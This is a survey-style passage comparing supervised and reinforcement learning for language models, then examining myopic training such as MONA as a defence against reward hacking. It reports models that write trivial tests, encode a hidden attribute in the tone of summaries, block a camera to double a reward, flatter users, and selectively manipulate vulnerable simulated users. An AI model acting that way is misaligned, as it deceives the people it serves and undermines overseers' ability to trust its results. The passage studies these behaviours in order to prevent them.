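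The equivalence holds for any time horizon. If people approve or reject whole conversations, imitating every reply in the approved ones is the same as reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end. Both supervised and reinforcement learning can therefore optimize for either immediate or long-term results.

Three things break the match:

- **Negative signals.** If a rejected answer scores −1 instead of 0, reinforcement learning also makes it less likely, which imitation can't do directly. On average, over fresh answers, the direction is still the same, because the change only doubles the marks and subtracts a constant, and the constant cancels out just as a generous trainer's does under COACH. But individual batches differ. GRPO, a popular algorithm, subtracts the average mark of a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation. If people approve 2 answers out of 8, each approved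 answer gets +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If they approve all 8, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing, whereas imitation would still make all 8 answers more likely.

- **Old data.** The constant cancels only if the current model wrote the answers. If an earlier version gave an answer with probability 0.1 and the current one gives it with probability 0.3, a policy-gradient step has to count that answer three times to correct for the change. GRPO applies a correction of this kind token by token and limits its size, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Ordinary supervised learning counts every answer once, however old it is.

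- **Repeated steps.** A fresh batch is already old after one update. If a batch happens to contain a single approved answer and the developer keeps training on it, imitation will push that answer's probability towards 100%, even if people would have approved of many others.

### Supervised methods that learn from judgements

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Son and colleagues adapted for changing preferences, fits the language model to the comparisons in one stage. It relies on a fact about RLHF. With a KL penalty of strength β and a starting model π₀, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Rearranged, this means that

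r(y) = β log[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)] + a constant for the prompt

The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every reply. The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the implied rewards into the formula for preferences and minimise

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the reply that someone preferred and y⁻ is the other one. At the start, π equals π₀ and the predicted probability of the preference is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the prediction at β = 1 rises to σ(log 4) = 0.8.

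KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) comes closer to a trainer with two buttons, because it needs only single replies marked as desirable or undesirable. It uses the same implied reward as DPO, but compares it with a reference point based on how far the whole model has moved from its initial state. The loss falls when the rewards for desirable replies rise above the reference point and those for undesirable replies fall below it.

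Both methods can train on old human judgements, and both make disliked replies less likely, so both differ from imitating fresh, approved replies. *SuperHF* describes a method much closer to such imitation. It keeps RLHF's reward model but uses it to filter batches of the language model's own replies, then trains on the remaining replies with a supervised loss and a KL penalty. In the reported experiments, it scored higher on the training objective than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and did equally well when GPT-4 judged the replies' quality.

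### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Much of the recent debate about the two approaches began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers. The researchers trained a model on two tasks and then changed a rule in each. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use ones such as "left". An automatic checker supplied the rewards.

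| Task under the new rule | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are success rates and the navigation figures are the accuracy of individual steps. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule in every case, though only modestly in the card game, and supervised learning always made it worse.

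But the collapse may come more from the examples than from the method. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced it in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt had used the same instructions, so they suspected that the model had learned to ignore them. To check, they gave the model new instructions but scored it by the old rules, and in most cases it did nearly as well as in training. When they varied the instructions during training, for example by replacing "up" and "down" with random words explained in the prompt, the model did much better with instructions it had never seen.

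Lin and colleagues also trained models on worked reasoning, which helped with harder puzzles. When they varied the prompts too, supervised learning matched or beat their reinforcement learning baselines. However, the worked reasoning came from a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning on each task.

Hou and colleagues looked at how much data each method gets. They trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning, which used eight answers per problem, raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised learning on one correct answer per problem did worse, but it nearly caught up when given as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers brought it level or slightly ahead, possibly because wrong answers often contain correct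 intermediate steps.

The source of the answers also affected generalisation. With one answer per problem, training on a stronger model's answers generalised less well than training on answers from a copy of the model being trained that had already been through reinforcement learning. The best large dataset took 90% of its answers from that copy and 10% from the stronger model, and supervised learning on this mixture generalised better than reinforcement learning did. So supervised learning can use good data as effectively as reinforcement learning, but here the developer needed reinforcement learning to get most of the good data.

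The slogan that supervised learning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises is too simple. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies behind the slogan trained models under very different conditions, some only briefly or without long worked reasoning. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also attributes poor results at least partly to unfavourable training conditions.

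### Forgetting and fresh data

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing skills. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning by training a language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested each model on unrelated skills. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost intact, while those trained with supervised learning lost a good deal of theirs.

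Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised learning in two ways that might explain this. It uses answers the model generates during training, and it learns from rejected answers as well as approved ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the science questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | Fixed answers from elsewhere | The model's own fresh answers |
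|---|---|---|
| Approved answers only | Supervised learning: forgot more | Policy gradient with marks of 1 and 0: forgot little |
| Approved and rejected answers | SimPO, a relative of DPO: forgot more | GRPO: forgot little |

The improvement came from fresh data rather than from rejected answers. The method in the top right cell is the same as supervised learning on approved answers, so a developer can get this benefit of reinforcement learning with a supervised loss.

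Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and people approve of A and B. If the model drops C and keeps the other two in proportion, it gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering the model's own answers in this way leads to the policy closest to the original among those whose answers are always approved. In this example, its KL divergence from the original is 0.22. If the developer instead has the model imitate a teacher who always answers B, people will also approve of every answer, but the KL divergence is 1.20. In a small image-recognition task, KL divergence from the original model predicted forgetting almost perfectly (R² = 0.96), whichever training method was used. The relationship was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71).

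In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out the correct labels closest to what the model already did. Supervised learning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that the data matter more than the algorithm, though the researchers note that nobody has checked the pattern in the largest models.

The answers used for training don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised learning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but severe forgetting when all the answers came from the original model. In the three-answer example, one large batch from the original model would have been enough. But a language model can give so many different answers that one batch covers very few of them, so repeated training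 on it probably teaches those particular answers too well. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes freshness adjustable by updating the copy of the model that writes the answers only once every s training steps. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) instead starts with examples from elsewhere and changes them to resemble the model's own output.

### Why fresh answers help even without new judgements

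In RLHF, training on fresh answers has a puzzling advantage over training directly on people's comparisons of older answers. The reward model that scores the fresh answers was trained only on those comparisons, so the fresh answers add no information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, the two methods should give the same result.

Swamy and colleagues trained two models to summarise posts from an online forum, using DPO with the same settings for both. They trained the first directly on people's comparisons of summaries. For the second, they had the model write 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The second model won by 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the results, and the gap stayed about the same however many comparisons they used for training.

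Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. The developer can then use fresh answers to turn a good judge into a good writer. In their maze example, a model can learn what counts as success just by seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal, but to learn a policy directly, it needs to know the best direction in every cell. Knox and Stone made a similar argument for treating evaluations as reward.

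If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. They also tried scoring summaries by their word overlap with a reference text, which a judge can't do without knowing that text, and the advantage disappeared. These tests support the explanation, although both also changed the task in other ways. Other explanations did worse. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate fresh answers barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from quantity alone.

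These results don't show that a chatbot should consider more than its current reply. In the experiments by Hou, by Swamy and by their colleagues, and in the four-way comparison of forgetting, each score covered one complete answer. The methods differed in where the answers came from and how the model learned from them. Chu and colleagues' comparison is harder to interpret because their reinforcement learner could revise its answer several times after getting the checker's feedback, so the methods differed in both the source of the data and the number of steps.

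A TAMER learner gets evaluations of its own recent behaviour, so it already has the fresh data that these studies found valuable. Their evidence against imitating a fixed set of answers therefore does not count against treating a trainer's evaluations as labels, which is what TAMER does.

### What scoring single replies costs in a conversation

To measure the harm from short-sightedness, researchers have to vary how much of the conversation counts towards a reply's score, as Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did in *CollabLLM*. They argue that training on single replies does little to encourage a chatbot to ask what the user wants. If someone requests help with an article, an immediate draft looks more helpful than a question about tone, even if the draft then needs several rounds of corrections.

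Their method scores each reply by how the conversation goes afterwards. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the expected score of the resulting conversation. That score combines task success with a rating for engagement, minus a penalty for length. Because the conversation gets one score at the end, the chatbot can't raise its score by stretching the conversation out to collect more praise.

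In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes the code at once, but the code also removes common words that the user wanted to keep. The trained model first asks about the user's requirements and then gets the code right. Writing the code at once scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but asking first scored much higher when the score included the next two or three turns.

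Wu and colleagues compared rewards based only on the immediate reply with rewards that also covered the next one, two or three turns, in a task where the model helped a simulated user write a document. Including later turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement. An immediate reward did worse even when it covered efficiency and engagement as well as the task. This is the most direct evidence that scoring single replies leads to worse results, because the comparison changed the reward and not the algorithm.

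They then used the longer-term scores with four training methods. In the table, "document" is similarity to a target article, "code" is the percentage of programs that passed their tests, and "maths" is the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Document | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained further | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Supervised learning on the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
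| PPO, starting from the supervised model | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO on stored conversations | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| DPO continued on fresh conversations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

All four trained models, including the one trained by plain imitation, worked towards the same long-term goal, so a supervised loss doesn't force a chatbot to be short-sighted. But imitation barely improved on telling the model to ask questions. Further training on fresh conversations usually helped, but the models that received it had also trained for longer.

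In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained one were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the untrained model. But neither of the other assistants had received the same training with immediate scores, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it gave a direct answer to only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%. Some users complained that it asked for information they had already provided.

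Wu and colleagues present their method as reinforcement learning, but their score is also a good example of a label. It estimates the full value of one reply, including its consequences, so the model can choose the reply with the highest score without adding anything up over later turns. Knox and Stone asked their trainers for this kind of estimate, but here the consequences come from a simulation, as they did for Liang and colleagues' shoppers. The simulated conversations continue with the model's current policy, so the score is an action value for that policy and has to be updated as the model improves.

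Other researchers have pursued the same long-term goal with different training methods. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) classifies CollabLLM as training on fixed conversation logs and proposes training against a live simulated user instead. That classification fits CollabLLM's stored-data versions but not the ones that trained on fresh conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains the simulated user, then freezes it while the chatbot learns. In both cases the chatbot learns to do well with a simulated user, so the result depends on how closely that user resembles real ones.

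A score that arrives only at the end also brings back the problem that TAMER was designed to avoid, which is working out which turns deserve the credit. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), this gets harder as interactions get longer. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) therefore uses the final outcome to train a model that scores each turn, and tests this in mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. The chatbot again gets an evaluation for each turn, but a model infers it from the outcome instead of a person giving it on the spot.

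## Whether judging each action at once stops the learner from manipulating the trainer

If a chatbot's training score depends on how the rest of the conversation goes, it can raise the score by helping the user or by changing what satisfies the user. Any learner that maximises future evaluations has the same two options. If it can make the trainer easier to please or interfere with how evaluations are recorded, all its later evaluations may go up. The safety argument for treating evaluations as labels is that a short-sighted learner gains nothing from such manipulation, because the benefit arrives after the evaluation it is trying to maximise.

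Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy-theory example fits this argument. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations converts him to the conspiracy theory, while one that maximises only his immediate evaluation does not, because at first he dislikes the content that would convert him.

The argument is weaker if the trainer sees nothing wrong with the manipulative action and rates it as highly as an ordinary one. The short-sighted learner then has no incentive either to manipulate the trainer or to avoid doing so, and its choice depends on its habits and on chance.

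### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014 Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This is TAMER's rule with a more careful trainer. Christiano expected the design's failures to be mild, because an agent with a careless overseer would act carelessly, whereas an agent pursuing a badly specified goal has reason to hide the mistake from its designer.

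Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state the learner is trained to choose the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward from the task. The second is the trainer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The sum leaves out rewards from later steps. To train a neural network this way, the researchers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and treat every step as a separate task. If the approval equaled the best return available from the next state, the sum would be Q* and the short-sighted learner would behave perfectly, as in the original argument for labels.

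Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result about incentives, using a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. A learner has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity it is trained to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects all later states and rewards, so the learner has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA the chain stops at the current step, so the learner has no incentive to act now in ways that would win approval later. It still has an incentive to make the trainer think well of its present action.

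This result covers only the incentives that training creates. A model that acquired other aims could still carry out a long plan, and a short-sighted learner could by chance carry out the first half of a manipulative plan because that half looked good.

### Three test environments

In the main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same evaluations. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions, much as in Knox and Stone's comparison of discount factors.

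In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program scored by how many of those tests it passed. A second language model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA's learner got a lower training reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

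MONA probably worked here partly because the grader rated trivial tests slightly below thorough ones. In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are just as correct as thorough ones, so a short-sighted learner should be indifferent between them. Lindner replied that the grader probably favoured thorough tests without being told to, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks this preference is realistic, since a person would also find ten trivial tests odd.

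The second environment involved loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A language model first summarised the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided using only its summary. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA's learner scored roughly that. The ordinary learner scored higher and almost never triggered the penalty, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply but MONA's did not.

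In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, the learner should push one box into a hole on a small grid. The learner earns +1 per box, and the run ends when a camera detects a box going in. A learner that blocks the camera can collect the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for their neural-network learners.

| Behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
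|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

The approval in this test came from a computed policy that performs the task perfectly, so MONA had an ideal trainer. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to a learner that already blocked the camera every time, and the learner stopped. This is good evidence that MONA changes the incentive rather than just keeping the learner from discovering the exploit.

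### When outcomes leak into the approval

In MONA, approval has to be based on a forecast of an action's results, not on the results themselves. Farquhar and colleagues showed why in a variant of the loan task, where they scored each summary by how well a separate, frozen model made the loan decision from it. The learner still optimised one step at a time, but each step's score now depended on the later decision. Because the frozen model responded to tone, the learner went back to using tone to convey nationality.

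This conflicts with the best remedy for a trainer's mistaken foresight, which is to simulate the outcome. Liang and colleagues showed judges a simulated outcome before asking for their evaluation, and Wu and colleagues scored each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. Both methods correct the trainer's poor forecasts, but they also reward the learner for whatever produces a good-looking outcome. Farquhar and colleagues, who rank six ways of producing approval by safety, discuss the first method. They expect the trainer's own foresight to be safer than simulated outcomes for very capable systems, provided that other techniques deal with misleading single replies.

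| Basis for the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The trainer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The learner can use only plans that the trainer could carry out |
| The trainer predicts how useful the action will be if the learner carries on | The learner can gain by making an action look more useful than it is |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
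| The trainer finishes the task in a simulator | The learner can nudge the trainer into completing the exploit |
| The learner finishes the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The learner finishes the task in the real world | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. Wu and colleagues' method fits the fifth row.

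Outcomes can also affect approval through the trainer's forecasts. Filan takes up an objection that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made in 2020. A trainer judges an action by imagining where it leads, and the imagined result may look good for a bad reason. This happens when the trainer foresees the good result but not how the learner will get it. A trainer who doesn't foresee the result gives the set-up no extra approval, and one who foresees both the result and the trick behind it disapproves. Lindner doubts that a person thinking a plan through will often foresee the result and miss the trick, but he agrees that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan also gives the example of a learner that hands the job to another program or a company. The trainer may correctly predict that the job will get done and have no idea how.

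In practice, a designer would usually have to train a model to predict approval, which adds another source of error. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict the exploit, then using the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best learner never blocked the camera, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that a learner that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and longer training could bring back either competence or cheating. Most settings had a single run.

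### Flattery pays at once

A short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation that works within one step. If a flattering reply gets a better rating than an honest one, a learner with γ = 0 will flatter. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this problem.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

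Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative reply gains 1 point from each of them and loses 1 point with anyone else. Using it on everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. Using it only on vulnerable users raises the average by 0.02, so training encourages it. This requires no foresight, only the ability to tell users apart. Targeted manipulation is also hard to catch, because a reviewer who reads 20 conversations chosen at random has a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

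The users in Williams and Carroll's experiments were simulated, and some were designed to be vulnerable, so the results show what training on user feedback can produce but not how often it does so in real products.

A related problem occurred in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. According to the passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*,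 the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had previously limited flattery.

Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery wins when

0.5w > 0.2(1 − w)

which is when w is above about 0.29. A developer can cross this threshold without either signal getting any worse.

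OpenAI named user ratings as one likely cause among several. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, goes further, saying the company blamed overtraining on those ratings. It also reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but favourable user ratings in a trial release persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might catch flattery that people tire of, just as hindsight revealed that a chatbot had misled the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study. But it also rewards a model for anything that keeps people satisfied over time, including changing what they want, an incentive that the short horizon had removed.

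Farquhar and colleagues argue that exploits within one step are usually easier to detect and fix, because the learner has fewer ways to cheat and less time to lead the trainer into unfamiliar situations. Their programming experiment offers some support. The learner sometimes wrote programs that simply listed the expected answers, and a penalty on long programs was enough to discourage this. Liang and colleagues' findings are less reassuring, since shoppers failed to notice that a chatbot was misleading them in a conversation short enough to read in full.

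### Selection over many rounds

A developer can reintroduce foresight by choosing among learners, even if no single update takes later rewards into account. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. After a fixed interval, the developer scores them all, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, and makes small random changes to their settings. The developer can base each learner's score on all the reward it earned over the interval.

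Suppose each learner has its own trainer and normally earns +1 per step. One learner has picked up a habit by chance. Every tenth step, it does something that earns 0 but raises all its trainer's later evaluations by 0.05. Over 100 steps the habit costs 10 and gains

0.05 × (90 + 80 + … + 10) = 22.5

so this learner finishes with 112.5 points, against 100 for the others, and the developer copies it. With an interval of 40 steps, the habit would cost 4 and gain only 3, so the developer would tend to discard it.

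The learner's own updates work against the manipulative habit, since the manipulative action earns 0 where another action would have earned 1. The outcome depends on whether these updates remove the habit faster than selection spreads it. If the manipulative action also earned 1, the updates would not work against it.

Companies select among models more loosely. OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that gradually made people dependent on it could do well on patterns of use, even if every training update was based on a single reply. A developer could reduce this selection pressure by asking people who have never used any of the candidate models to judge them.

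A lone learner can also benefit from changing its trainer if the change happens quickly enough. COACH's record of past actions, at its longest setting, let one press reward everything the robot had done over several minutes. An action that put the trainer in a generous mood would have received some of the credit for the praise that followed. With a method like this, how far back a press can reach matters as much as the discount factor. Short-sightedness also removes only the incentive to change people, so a short-sighted music service could still turn its listener into a jazz fan without having any incentive to do so.

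### What the trainer can't recognise

MONA's drawback is that the learner can't learn a good strategy if its trainer doesn't recognise the steps as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts at first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a learner trained with MONA would have found such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

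The learner can still surpass its trainer, because judging a step is easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the return the trainer's own policy would get from the next state, the learner does at least as well as the trainer from every state. Suppose the trainer in the corridor would toss a coin in every cell but can accurately predict how well that would go. The trainer's return from cell 1 is about 1.54. A learner that takes the step with the best prediction in each cell walks straight to the goal and gets 2.71. It also avoids the positive circuit, because in cell 3 finishing is worth 1, while stepping back and leaving the rest to the coin-tosser is worth only 0.69.

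But if this trainer wrongly believed that jumping over two cells ended in a fall, the learner would never learn to jump, however long it trained. More capable learners may find more good strategies that trainers misjudge, so judging each action at once could block more of these strategies just when trainers most need protection from manipulation.

Helping the trainer is one way to reduce this drawback. A panel of experts could debate a puzzling move before judging it, or the trainer could take more time or consult an AI system. Filan, who knows Go well, thinks a top professional might have given Move 37 a fairly high score, since Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it. People have to look about ten moves ahead to understand some of the opening moves that programs have discovered. However, a stronger forecaster is also more likely to foresee a good result without explaining how it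 comes about.

Another way is to let the learner look a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, the horizon, and then adds the trainer's approval of where the learner ends up. In Camera Dropbox, learners with unreliable approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they blocked the camera if the horizon was too long. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the learner could look further ahead without blocking it. The designer of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so the horizon would have to be a cautious guess.

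### Measuring whether the protection is worth its cost

MONA can miss good strategies that the trainer doesn't foresee, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. The three environments don't measure how much performance is lost this way, because the unforeseen strategy in each was a bad one. MONA gave up some training reward in them and did better at the real task.

Suppose ordinary reinforcement learning finds a strategy that no trainer would have foreseen. With probability q it is good and gains G compared with the best plan the trainer would approve. Otherwise it is harmful and loses L. Ruling out such strategies is worthwhile if

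q < L ÷ (G + L)

If a harmful surprise does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, ordinary reinforcement learning is the better choice only when more than 90% of surprises are good. Nobody has measured this share, q, and it probably varies a great deal between tasks.

Filan suggests measuring how much performance MONA gives up by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far the learner surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and said that such programs are no longer that hard to train. But Go's rules define winning exactly, so the experiment wouldn't measure how well MONA prevents the learner from exploiting flawed scoring. To measure both, a researcher could add a scoring flaw that the amateur can't see, and record how well the learner plays and how often it exploits the flaw.

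The same test should include ordinary reinforcement learning with a monitor that looks for cheating, because a developer would otherwise use that. Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring ahead of MONA for the systems of early 2025, reasoning that those systems' mistakes were still limited in scale and could be fixed. MONA would be worth using if it prevented exploits that the monitor missed and the developer could accept the loss of playing strength. For systems that learn from people, the researcher would also have to compare the trainers with people who had never interacted with the learner, to check whether the trainers had changed.
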